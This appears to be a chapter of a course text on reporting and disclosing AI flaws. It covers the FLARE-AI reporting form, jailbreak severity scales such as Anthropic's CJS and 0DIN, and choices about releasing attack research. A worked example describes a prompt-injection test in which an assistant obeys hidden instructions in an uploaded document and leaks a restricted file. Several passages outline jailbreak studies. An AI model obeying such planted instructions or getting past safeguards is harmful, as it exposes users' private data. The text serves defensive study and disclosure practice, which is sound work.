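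The finder decides where the report goes. FLARE-AI doesn't store it by default, and she can download the file and send it herself. If she wants help, the form preselects developers, coordinators and databases that fit her answers, and she can change the selection. The design also allows recipients to see different amounts of detail, so that a developer gets the full technical details while an incident database gets only public information.

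### When the evidence is illegal

Most advice on reporting is to keep proof of the flaw and attach it to the report. But sexual images of children can be illegal to possess whatever the tester's motive, so a tester who follows that advice may commit one offence by saving the image and another by sending it. Longpre and colleagues call these strict-liability cases. FLARE-AI's main convenience would make this worse, because one submission could send the image to a dozen organisations.

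Of the 12 systems surveyed, only the AI Incident Database included guidance on such material in its form, though Google's security programme directed researchers to a separate channel for illegal content.

Child-safety experts warned that people might file these cases under several headings, including sexualisation, human rights and harm to children, so a warning under only one heading would miss some cases. They recommended sending detailed evidence to a specialist authority, following its instructions, and a version without sensitive material to FLARE-AI. Some experts wanted to remove the free-text boxes from the FLARE-AI version, because even a detailed description might be unlawful to distribute.

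FLARE-AI uses a stricter rule. If the finder answers "yes" to the question about such material, it blocks the report and directs her to the authorities. This is safer for her and for everyone who would have received the file, but the developer still needs to know that a safeguard failed, even if it must not receive the image from her. The experts' stripped-down report could have included that warning with only the model's name and a ticked box.

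In the United States, the specialist authority is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Its CyberTipline takes reports from the public and online companies and makes them available to the police. Traverse Legal's *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* explains that US providers must also preserve the reported material and related records for a year. That duty applies to providers, so it doesn't give students permission to keep a copy. Other countries have their own hotlines and laws, so a course should name the right contact before anyone starts testing.

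### A report on the commercial product

Under Clause 8 of the university's rule sheet, the learner must talk to the course staff before she tests a real product. Suppose the product is an assistant that answers questions about a company's files, and the staff confirm that the vendor allows customers to test inside their own workspaces.

She has no planted marker to look for, so she makes her own. She opens a trial workspace with two of her own accounts, a manager's and an employee's. She saves an invented personnel record containing a random string in the manager's private folder, which the employee account can't open. From the employee account, she uploads a document with a hidden instruction and asks the assistant an ordinary question about leave. She does this in 20 fresh conversations, then repeats the test 20 times with the hidden instruction removed from the document.

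| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and route | The assistant's web version, with the version number from its settings page; employee account; underlying model unknown |
| Time and place | 24 March, 14:00 to 16:30 UTC; United Kingdom; conversation identifiers attached |
| Expected behaviour | According to the vendor's help page, the assistant uses only files that the user may open |
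| Observation | The string appeared in 6 of 20 conversations with the hidden instruction and in 0 of 20 without it |
| Inference | The assistant obeyed text in an uploaded document, and it could read a file that the user couldn't open |
| Uncertainty | Whether other companies' workspaces are at risk (not tested); whether other versions have the flaw; the true success rate |
| Who could be affected | Probably customers who keep restricted files in the same workspace as ordinary ones |
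| Harm so far | None known; every record in the test was invented |
| Already public? | No; the course staff know, but the class does not |
| Suggested fix | Check the user's permissions before the assistant opens a file |
| Restricted attachment | Both documents and all 40 conversations, for the vendor's security team only |

The second set of 20 conversations is worth the extra hour because, without it, the vendor could reply that the assistant sometimes leaks files no matter what the user uploads. If the hidden instruction made no difference, all six leaks would occur in the same set only about 2% of the time.

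Even if the vendor disputes her inference, it still has to explain her observation. If she set up the folder badly and the employee account had access after all, the second half of her inference is wrong, but the string did appear six times, and she hasn't accused the vendor of something she can't prove. If she had written only "the assistant leaks private files", one mistake about a folder setting would have discredited the whole report.

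The suggested fix also matters. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, treats a problem as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, could soon cause concrete harm if used maliciously, and has a specific and feasible technical fix. Most of the problems that Transluce finds in models' behaviour don't meet this definition. Nobody knows how to stop language models from ever obeying hidden instructions, so the part of the learner's finding about the model's behaviour might not qualify. But the file permissions can be fixed, and a report that describes them separately gives the vendor a problem it can fix quickly.

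In FLARE-AI, she would answer "no" to harm, "yes" to malicious use and "no" to child sexual abuse material, which makes this a vulnerability report. She keeps the attachment separate so that, once any embargo has ended, she can share the rest with her class without handing out a working attack.

### Evidence that is safe to show a reviewer

Learners often want to show their findings to a teacher or an employer, who doesn't need a working attack or a stranger's data. *Evidence Capture for AI Red Team Findings*, an online SecureTheCloud Labs course with no named author, teaches a "reviewer-safe" format for this. The template has 11 fields: objective, scope, preconditions, expected control, synthetic evidence, observed behaviour, uncertainty, risk, remediation, confidence and conclusion.

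The course tells learners to leave out secrets, customer records, reusable payloads and raw output from live attacks. They also record what happened separately from what they think it means. The uncertainty field covers what they didn't test, what they assumed and what the finding can't prove. The proposed remedy has to match the gap they observed, so a learner who saw one hidden instruction succeed shouldn't recommend that the company rebuild its whole security system.

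A companion page, SecureTheCloud Labs' *AI Red Team Scenario Design Overview*, gives the example of an assistant that summarises customers' support cases. The learner invents a case that involves no real customer and contains untrusted text, then tests whether the assistant treats that text as information or follows it as an instruction.

The template is good practice for careful writing, but it is incomplete as a flaw report. It has no fields for the model's version, the number of attempts or the steps to reproduce the result. The course describes a good finding as reproducible, yet it tells learners to omit the input needed to reproduce it. A reviewer can therefore judge whether the conclusion follows from the description but can't check whether the description is true. The course involves no attacks, so its learners don't encounter this problem. A student who uses the template on the personnel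 chatbot should add the missing fields and keep the payload in a separate file, as the learner did for the vendor.

Rewriting also takes judgement, because a skilled reader can reconstruct a hidden instruction from a close enough description. A step-by-step account of how the wording got past a particular filter may be as useful to an attacker as the instruction itself.

### FLARE-AI since its launch

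FLARE-AI opened to the public on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration. Zhu and colleagues said it would deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, the form produced a file and a list of suggested recipients, and the finder had to send the file herself. The organisations that advised on the design, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, aren't necessarily accepting reports through it.

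The clearest sign of adoption is a connection to VINCE, CERT/CC's system for coordinating fixes with vendors. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists there review reports from FLARE-AI and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes. This partly solves the problem of reports that reach only one company, because a coordinator can check whether other vendors have the same weakness.

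But VINCE was replaced less than three months after the launch. SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reports that CISA opened a successor, which it hosts itself, on 17 September and told users to update their procedures. FLARE-AI's connection will keep working for new cases only if someone moves it to the new system. The successor also uses different terms, such as "supplier" for the company responsible, so anyone who converts reports between formats has to keep the conversion up to date.

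Competing schemes may divide reports again. In August, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, announced a platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). The US government has been planning a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that would use AI, and Carnegie Mellon University sees FLARE-AI as a possible part of that effort. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown, but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

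In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, warns that reporting schemes can attract large numbers of trivial reports and that they need credible organisations behind them. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June would address the need for credible backing by requiring NIST to set standards for AI flaw reports and maintain a central database. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill.

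Report volume is already a problem elsewhere. HackerOne received 22% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Ng, and it uses AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates. A form that makes reporting easier could add to recipients' workload, especially if every report goes to several of them at once. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team about near-identical reports with slightly different prompts and suggested using software that compares the reports' meaning. Recipients would need similar software because two people who find the same flaw will rarely describe it in the same words.

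Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster sorting or better coordination. Their evidence so far consists mainly of comments from people who tried early versions. The organisations they consulted were mostly in North America and Europe, so the form may suit those regions' laws and institutions better than others'. Small developers may also struggle to build software to receive reports automatically. The form doesn't prepare submissions for regulators, so a company with a legal duty to report an incident would still have to do that separately.

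They also warn that a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing reports centrally, but the recipients do store them, so each extra recipient adds another place from which a report could leak. According to Google's figures, researchers saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the software vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. But Help Net Security reports that attackers began using one flaw, which an AI agent had discovered in remote-access software, within four days of its public disclosure. A finder who sends a report to 12 organisations may get the flaw repaired sooner, but has to trust all 12 to keep the attachment safe until then.

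## How is the severity of a finding scored, and who decides?

The vendor that receives the learner's report probably has others waiting, so someone has to decide how serious the flaw she reported is. A severity score expresses that judgement as a number or a level. It rates the flaw regardless of how well the finder worked, whereas a teacher's rubric grades the learner's work.

Companies use severity scores to decide which flaws to fix first and how much to pay the people who found them. A score can also help officials decide whether a finding calls for a warning or a restriction, and help a finder and a vendor agree on how much to publish.

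These decisions depend on different facts. Whether criminals already know a technique matters a great deal for the order of repair but should matter much less for payment, since the finder did the same work even if someone else leaks the technique a day later. A single score can't serve all these purposes equally well, and several of the problems below come from using one for all of them.

### Lessons from ordinary software flaws

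Security teams have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for nearly two decades. It scores each software vulnerability from 0 to 10, so a vendor and a hospital in different countries can discuss the same flaw in the same terms.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that a CVSS score leaves out whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can reach the affected machine, and what its owner would lose. A flaw that scores 6 on a public server under attack is therefore more urgent than one that scores 9 on a disconnected test machine. The essay cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random.

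Security specialists have built other systems to fill the gaps. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, an organisation that follows it can cover the same risk with about an eighth of the repair work that CVSS would require. Another system uses a decision tree to recommend an action instead of producing a number. CISA recently adopted it in place of CVSS to set federal agencies' repair deadlines.

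AI companies began to design a CVSS-like scale for jailbreaks at about the time the US government stopped setting deadlines by CVSS. A shared vocabulary for severity is still useful, but this history is a reason not to choose the response to a finding by its score alone.

### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The restriction lasted until 30 June.

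Anthropic disputed the finding's severity. In its own tests, several less capable models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the demonstrations. It called the case borderline and said it involved routine defensive work. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted a similar argument that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the ability to answer them would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

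Anthropic gave a copy of the White House's report on the jailbreak to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, to get an outside opinion. She said Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic, the company under suspicion, had still chosen its own reviewer, because no established body existed to do the review.

Anthropic then trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. The new classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, confirmed this result. The figure covers only that technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new one.

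The government and the company disagreed about whether the same finding was an emergency. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had concluded the industry had no consistent method for evaluating jailbreaks. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies in its Glasswing programme.

### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

The draft that Anthropic published after restoring access covers only jailbreaks that unlock cybersecurity abilities. It sorts them into five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

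A prompt that gets past a safeguard doesn't necessarily produce anything dangerous. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests as a "safety margin", because Anthropic would rather refuse some legitimate users than let a harmful request through. A user who gets one of these harmless requests past the classifier may get only ordinary debugging help. The scale therefore measures what the attacker gains and how easily other attackers could gain it too.

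| Axis | Question for the grader | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far beyond existing tools does the jailbreak take an attacker? | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
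| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into a running attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain, the first axis, depends on how much the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers. Ease of weaponization, the third, depends on how skilled the attacker must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes weeks of careful prompting but then produces expert-level work would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

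Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model reports 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those two, even though the model was supposed to replace that expert.

The grader scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Without this rule, a famous prompt that works everywhere on the first try would score points on the other three axes while giving attackers nothing new. One of Anthropic's CJS-0 examples, as reported by SecurityBrief UK, is a jailbreak that yields only a tutorial-level SQL injection, a well-known attack that slips commands into a website's database. At the other end of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that works across many offensive tasks is CJS-4.

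If the gain is above zero, the grader adds up the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. This level is a floor. Reviewers may raise it if they think the calculation understates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- The jailbreak has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a critical and previously unknown vulnerability in widely used software.
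- Nobody can fix the underlying weakness soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with another open finding.

Suppose a finder spends months on a secret technique that targets one vulnerability and usually fails. The technique would score zero for breadth and discoverability and probably little for ease, so its total would be low. The reviewers could still raise the level if the vulnerability were in software that runs half the world's web servers.

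The floor prevents a company from lowering a severity level after calculating it, but it offers less protection than it seems to because the company also chooses the four scores that produce the floor. A grader who wants a low result can apply a strict standard for capability gain at the start, and a zero there ends the process before the rule about raising levels applies.

### When the same jailbreak drops to zero

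Anthropic shows the effect of the first axis with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, a logging program built into many other programs. The vulnerability became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on affected machines.

In the example, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and uses it to discover Log4Shell, which no other tool or model could find. The capability gain would have been large, so the finding would have received a more serious level. If someone jailbroke a present-day model and it found the same bug, the gain would be zero and the finding would be CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell. The model's behaviour is essentially the same in both cases, but the scores differ because the baseline, meaning what attackers can do without the jailbreak, has changed.

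This is sensible for someone deciding what to repair today. But a score soon becomes meaningless without a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. A company that compares this year's average severity with last year's could mistake better public tools for better safeguards.

A moving baseline can also hide a growing problem. Suppose five companies release equally capable models and someone can jailbreak each of them. Each company could say that its jailbreak adds nothing, because an attacker could get the same help from the other four. All five would score zero for capability gain, although attackers would be worse off if all five fixed their models. The comparison is more convincing when the alternative is a scanner or a downloadable model that nobody can withdraw. If the alternative is another company's jailbroken product, a grader should record that separately, since that company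 can fix it.

The Fable 5 dispute was about the same axis. If less capable models could do everything the jailbreak unlocked, the finding would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale, and the restriction would look like a mistake. The draft would therefore settle the argument that led to it in favour of the company that led the drafting. The axis still makes sense, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains little from a jailbreak, but someone outside the company should check the comparison. They should also check whether the same technique could have unlocked more than the Amazon researchers demonstrated, since reproducing the demonstrations on weaker models doesn't rule that out.

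### Publishing a technique raises its score

A jailbreak that a trusted finder keeps secret scores zero for discoverability. If she posts it online, that score rises to the maximum, and the total may rise enough to move the jailbreak up a severity level, even though the technique is the same.

Scoring public jailbreaks higher makes sense for prioritising repairs, since they are more urgent to fix. Using the same score for other purposes causes problems. If a company pays by severity level, a finder could earn more by leaking her technique before reporting it, unless the programme's rules forbid this. A confidentiality agreement can lower the score of a jailbreak reported under it, even if nobody has repaired the model.

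The score is most misleading for decisions about publication. A low level doesn't mean the details are safe to release, since it may be low only because the finder hasn't released them. She could account for this by scoring the jailbreak twice, once under current conditions and once as if it were already public. The vendor would use the first score to schedule the repair, and both of them would use the second to decide what to publish.

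Secrecy also protects less when others can easily find the same technique. In research by one of the two critics discussed below, combining simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. Anthropic's draft allows for this by giving full marks to techniques so easy to find that they might as well be public. The grader still has to guess how easy a technique is to find, and a company that has just failed to find a jailbreak itself may overestimate the difficulty.

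### Why the personnel chatbot needs another scale

If a personnel chatbot reveals one employee's salary to another, the employer has a serious problem. It may have to tell the affected employee and a data protection regulator, and switch the chatbot off until someone repairs it. Anthropic's scale probably wouldn't cover this leak, because the scale is for jailbreaks that unlock cyber abilities, and this is a prompt injection that exposes private records. Even if the scale did cover it, the leak would score nothing, because it doesn't help anyone attack computers.

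The employer needs to ask whose records leaked, how many more the attacker could reach, whether an ordinary staff account is enough to carry out the attack, and whether the logs would reveal it. In the learner's finding about the commercial product, the vendor can give the file-permission fault an ordinary CVSS score, since software has always had faults like that, but it is harder to score the assistant's following a hidden instruction.

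OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which has reached version 0.8, could be used to score the severity of findings. It is meant for AI vulnerabilities in general, including data poisoning and manipulated models, and starts with the risks of AI agents. A Resilient Cyber essay says a jailbreak scale also belongs in AIVSS, though the essay's author is one of AIVSS's founding members.

Resilient Cyber's more important criticism is that severity depends on how a company uses the model. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot but an emergency in an agent that controls a company's servers. Anthropic can grade what a technique gets the model to do, but only the deployer knows which systems and data the model can reach. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations to skip assessing severity for their own deployments, as most did with CVSS.

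The programme 0DIN, which pays people for finding flaws in AI models, uses a formula that rewards very different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates the score as

10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × retargetability + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first two terms are the shares of tested vendors and models that the technique affects. Retargetability is the share of harmful subjects to which the finder can adapt the technique, and fidelity measures the quality of the output. 0DIN gives a score of 6.95 to an example technique that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and has an average fidelity of 80%.

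0DIN's formula has no term for what attackers could already do, so a jailbreak that made every tested model reproduce a library textbook perfectly, on every subject, would score 10. If the textbook's subject were computer attacks, the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. Both results are defensible, because 0DIN's formula measures how thoroughly a technique defeats safeguards, which is a fair basis for paying the finder, while Anthropic's scale comes closer to measuring the harm that could follow.

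| Scale | What it grades | Result | Does it compare with existing tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Software vulnerabilities | 0–10 | No |
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity | Jailbreaks that unlock cyber abilities | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Yes, and no gain means CJS-0 |
| 0DIN | Jailbreaks on several harmful subjects | 0–10 | No |

Readers learn little from a report that calls a jailbreak "high severity" unless it names the scale. None of the three can be used to answer the employer's questions about salaries, either.

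### The industry's version of November 2026

Anthropic called its scale an early draft and asked for criticism. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released the first version of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the framework is meant to give companies a common method for measuring attempts to bypass their models' cybersecurity safeguards. It therefore doesn't cover the personnel chatbot either.

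*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a design close to Anthropic's. The grader scores each of four components from 0 to 3 and measures capability gain against a moving baseline. Capability gain also limits the effect of the other components.

That limit is a stronger version of Anthropic's rule about zero gain. When a grader adds the four scores, a jailbreak that offers a slight gain but is public, broad and easy can get the same total as a secret one that offers a very large gain. Some people would accept that result, because many weak attackers can do as much damage as a few strong ones. The Forum's approach prioritizes what a jailbreak unlocks, which suits a government worried about national security better than a vendor trying to stop widespread petty crime.

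The highest score for capability gain is three in the Forum's framework and four in Anthropic's, so a report has to state which framework and version the grader used. The Forum set a 21 December deadline for comments, and the details may change again.

A framework from several companies is harder to tailor to one company's product, but the Forum's members develop the models it is used to grade, and they share an interest in keeping the number of critical findings low. Resilient Cyber wants an independent standards body to take over such work, because software vendors who maintained their own scoring systems would face the same doubts. Moving it to OWASP would reduce the companies' influence but not eliminate it, since the founding members of AIVSS include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as well as from NIST and the National Security Agency.

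Outsiders could judge the Forum's framework much better if its members published the ratings they gave to jailbreaks of their own models. If two companies rated the same jailbreak differently, the reasons would show which parts of the rubric were too vague.

### When the developer grades its own model

At present the developer usually decides how severe a finding is, which has practical advantages. Its staff can rerun the attack on the exact version of the model, see whether other users have tried it, and examine dangerous output without sending it to anyone. The developer also has to decide how to use its own engineers.

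The objection to letting a company score findings about its own models is that it has an interest in the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that developers often grade jailbreaks by unpublished rubrics, so a finding that one company rates as top severity may be rated very low by another. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and admitting that someone found a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. A written record of a serious risk could also help someone who later sues the company for negligence.

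Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers before release. FAR.AI finds that developers listen but dispute the severity of its findings and decide on their own when to fix the problems. Both writers rely mostly on their own experience. They can't show how often companies grade severity too low, because checking this would require the companies' rubrics and grades, which are unpublished.

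Finders also have an interest in the grade, because a higher one may bring them more money and a better reputation. Someone who has spent weeks on a jailbreak is unlikely to think it trivial. The developer will therefore be right in some disputes over grades. Outside review would help correct grades that are too high or too low, so it is easier to defend than trusting researchers instead of companies.

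### Grading against the documentation at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part in testing OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, at DEF CON in 2024. A panel from OLMo's safety programme judged the submissions and paid participants who showed that the model's documentation needed to change.

The panel therefore compared the model's behaviour with the developer's description of it. Suppose the documentation says that a model refuses to give medical doses, and a participant shows that it gives them in 30 of 100 conversations. The panel can accept that the documentation is wrong without estimating how many people might be poisoned. This method works for bias and bad advice as well as for security, and both sides can cite the same text when they argue.

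The weakness of this method is that developers who promise less have less to correct. A company could write that its model "may sometimes give dangerous advice" and then reject most reports as already covered. Reporting a small documentation error could also earn a payment, while reporting a dangerous but documented behaviour earned nothing. The method works well for deciding whether a report is valid, but someone still has to decide how urgent it is.

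Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which would adapt software security's disclosure process to AI. Developers would publish fuller documentation of what a model is for and what it should not do. The range of reportable problems could grow as people discovered new kinds, and software would check some claims. If the finder and the developer still disagreed, a panel independent of both would decide. This panel is central to the proposal and resembles the one available for disputes at the event.

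The panel would be most useful for problems the documentation doesn't cover, because the developer could otherwise decide that they aren't flaws. OLMo was an easy case because its developer is a non-profit that publishes its models openly and had agreed to the event. A company preparing to sell shares might be much less willing to let outsiders declare its main product critically flawed.

### The proposed right of appeal

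Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale and want other developers to help extend the approach to other catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons. They also ask every developer to publish its rubric in enough detail for an expert in the field to judge whether a finding qualifies as high severity. This would also save time, since finders could see in advance that a tutorial-level result was not worth reporting.

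A developer that grades findings itself would ideally let the finder appeal to an independent expert, who would apply the same rubric. The developer could still overrule the expert, but its leaders would have to approve the decision, and the developer would include it in published totals. A developer that regularly overruled experts to keep grades low would then damage its reputation.

Companies are more likely to agree to this demand because it is modest. It leaves them in control of their products and doesn't reveal the jailbreaks. A 50% overruling rate proves very little if a company heard only four appeals that year, so the company should publish the number of reports, appeals and overrulings, together with the original and revised grades.

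The proposal also depends on who pays and chooses the expert. Few people can judge whether a model's output would speed up a skilled attacker or a weapons scientist, and many of them work for AI companies or hope to. It would be better for an outside body to draw up a rota of reviewers than for the company to pick one for each dispute, as Anthropic did with Moussouris.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third-party clearinghouse to do the grading, using one rubric that all the leading developers helped write. Outside specialists would check any output that appeared to meet the standard for high severity. The clearinghouse would also publish how often people found jailbreaks in each model, how severe they were and how long they took to fix.

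A single grader would remove most of the inconsistency between companies, but its mistakes would affect all of them. It would also need access to the models and to some very dangerous material, so it would have to protect its files at least as well as the developers do. To judge how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, its staff would still have to keep testing what other models and tools can do, and regrade old findings as those capabilities changed.

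## What do researchers release, and what do they withhold?

A researcher who knows how severe a finding is must still decide which parts of it to publish. Besides the paper, a study of attacks on AI usually produces other material, including the software that ran the tests, the inputs that succeeded, the models' answers and the scores. The researcher can publish each of these, share it only with selected people, or withhold it entirely.

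Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and public-interest groups, sorts release choices by content, timing, audience and terms of use. The table lists the common options, roughly from most to least open.

| Option | Defender | Student | Reviewer | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Can test systems with the real attacks | Can study complete examples | Can rerun the study | Gets working attacks for free |
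| Code without payloads | Can run tests but must supply the attacks | Learns how testing works | Can inspect the method but not repeat the exact result | Saves engineering work but still needs attacks |
| Redacted examples | Learns what kind of attack to expect | Sees what a finding looks like | Can judge whether the interpretation is plausible | Gets ideas, and perhaps enough to rebuild the attack |
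| Aggregate results | Learns which systems are weak | Learns little about technique | Can check the arithmetic | Learns which targets to try |
| Full material on request | Gets everything, if approved | Often lacks the credentials to ask | Can rerun the study, if approved | Must deceive the gatekeeper or steal a copy |
| Delayed release | Gains time for repairs if told privately, but otherwise stays uninformed | Gets material that may be out of date | Cannot check the claim until later | Can still use it on unrepaired copies |
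| Nothing | Learns only what the finder reports privately | Learns nothing | Has nothing to check | Must find the attack alone |

The order is only rough because researchers can combine options. A researcher might publish aggregate results today, share the prompts with approved reviewers next week and release everything in a year.

Releasing everything makes most sense when attackers could easily get the same help elsewhere, which is the first factor in Shevlane and Dafoe's account of disclosure. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can turn a plain request into the right command for a security tool, and it links to a public code repository. Its 8,504 pairs of requests and commands were built from the tools' official manuals, so no single command reveals much. The whole collection is more useful than the manuals because people can train models on it,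 a benefit that someone checking the dataset item by item would miss. After such training, a small model produced exactly the right command for 32.2% of requests without hints, up from 19.7%.

Redaction is difficult because the person doing it has to guess what a skilled reader could reconstruct. In a hypothetical case from Partnership on AI, an organisation publishes only the parts of its research it considers safe, and a student uses them to reverse-engineer the system and makes it public.

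A researcher who delays release may announce a fixed date, release weaker versions first, or wait for an event, such as another group coming close to the same result. For a security flaw, the obvious event is a repair, but the first repair may not stop every attack. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI agents attack and repair flawed software. In 92 of 524 test periods after a defending agent had stopped the original attack, another attack still worked. Some of those periods fell partway through a repair, so the share may be lower for finished repairs. Whoever finds a flaw should still try variations of the attack before ending an embargo.

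### How much does a working example add?

Researchers usually withhold a payload because it would save an attacker work. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) measured how much work would be saved for ordinary software flaws. Each of their benchmark's 430 tasks includes writing a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that a flaw exists. Three security experts graded these demonstrations from 1 to 4 by how little work they would leave for an attacker. At level 1, the demonstration only proves that an attacker can reach the flaw. At level 4, it achieves the attacker's aim or needs only trivial changes to do so.

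Two AI agents then tried to build full attacks, with and without a working demonstration to start from. At level 4, the agent using a DeepSeek model succeeded in 15 of 27 tasks without the demonstration and 26 with it, while the agent using a Xiaomi model went from 21 to 26. At level 3, which had 24 tasks, the DeepSeek agent went from 14 successes to 17 and the Xiaomi agent from 11 to 18. Saebo and colleagues saw the main jump in usefulness between levels 2 and 3.

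The level 4 result is partly true by definition, since a demonstration at that level is already close to a full attack. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat all examples alike. A demonstration that only crashes a program may be reasonable to publish even when a more complete one is not. The grades require judgement, and pairs of experts gave the same grade only 52.5% of the time, although they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a demonstration belonged above or below the line between levels 2 and 3. The figures can't be applied directly to jailbreaks or hidden instructions.

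### The chatbot lab and the commercial product

The university can release nearly everything in its personnel chatbot lab, including the code, invented records, scenario, rule sheet and rubric. The university owns the target chatbot, nobody relies on it, and the setup script creates a new marker for each student.

The university could publish the exercise materials except for the documents whose hidden instructions have worked on the chatbot. Students who could download those documents would learn less, and some of the documents might also work on real products that read uploaded files. The university could send them to teachers on request and publish one redacted example that describes the hidden instruction's purpose instead of quoting it. Withholding the rest would hardly hinder reviewers, because they can set up an identical chatbot and test their own documents.

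The learner's finding about the commercial product needs much more caution. At first she should publish nothing and send the vendor her full report, including the restricted attachment. Once the vendor has fixed the file permissions and she has checked the fix, she can publish an outline of her method and the number of leaks with and without the hidden instruction. She should keep withholding the instruction's wording, because the vendor's assistant and those of other companies may still obey it.

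The answers differ mainly because different people bear the risk. If the university releases too much, its exercise becomes too easy, but if the learner does, the vendor's customers, who never agreed to take part, could lose private records. Withholding material also affects reviewers differently. Anyone can rebuild the lab, but only the vendor can restore the version of the product the learner attacked. Once the vendor has repaired the product, her document would therefore give outside reviewers little to test, while an attacker could try it on every similar product.

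### Four published choices

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had one AI model try to get forbidden answers from three others. It succeeded in four of 15 conversations. Owiredu-Ashley lists the evaluation code, conversation logs and scores as released but withholds the successful prompts, arguing that the exact wording could help attackers more than it helps research. Researchers can request the prompts from the author. Two of the five goals are also secret, and summaries of those are available only to "verified AI safety researchers", which is a stricter stated condition than the one for seeing a working prompt.

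The released items also include the attacking model, which Owiredu-Ashley trained not to refuse to write attacks after GPT-4 had refused about 85% of such requests in early trials. Withholding a few prompts achieves little if anyone can download the model that wrote them and ask for more, so releasing "code without payloads" is a meaningful limit only when the code can't easily produce new payloads.

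Heldt and colleagues had a stronger reason for secrecy, since some of the flaws they studied had not been fixed. They are withholding the target software, exploit instructions, fixes and raw transcripts of the agents' work until coordinated disclosure is complete. They also replaced the names of weakness types with labels such as "Group 1". They released anonymised outcomes and analysis scripts that readers can use to recompute the paper's numerical tables. Readers could detect an arithmetic mistake this way, but not whether a faulty grading program had counted a failed attack as a success.

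They also invite researchers to request controlled access and promise to help them reproduce the study in full. Published solutions could spoil later tests of AI models, so part of the reason for controlling access will remain after the repairs.

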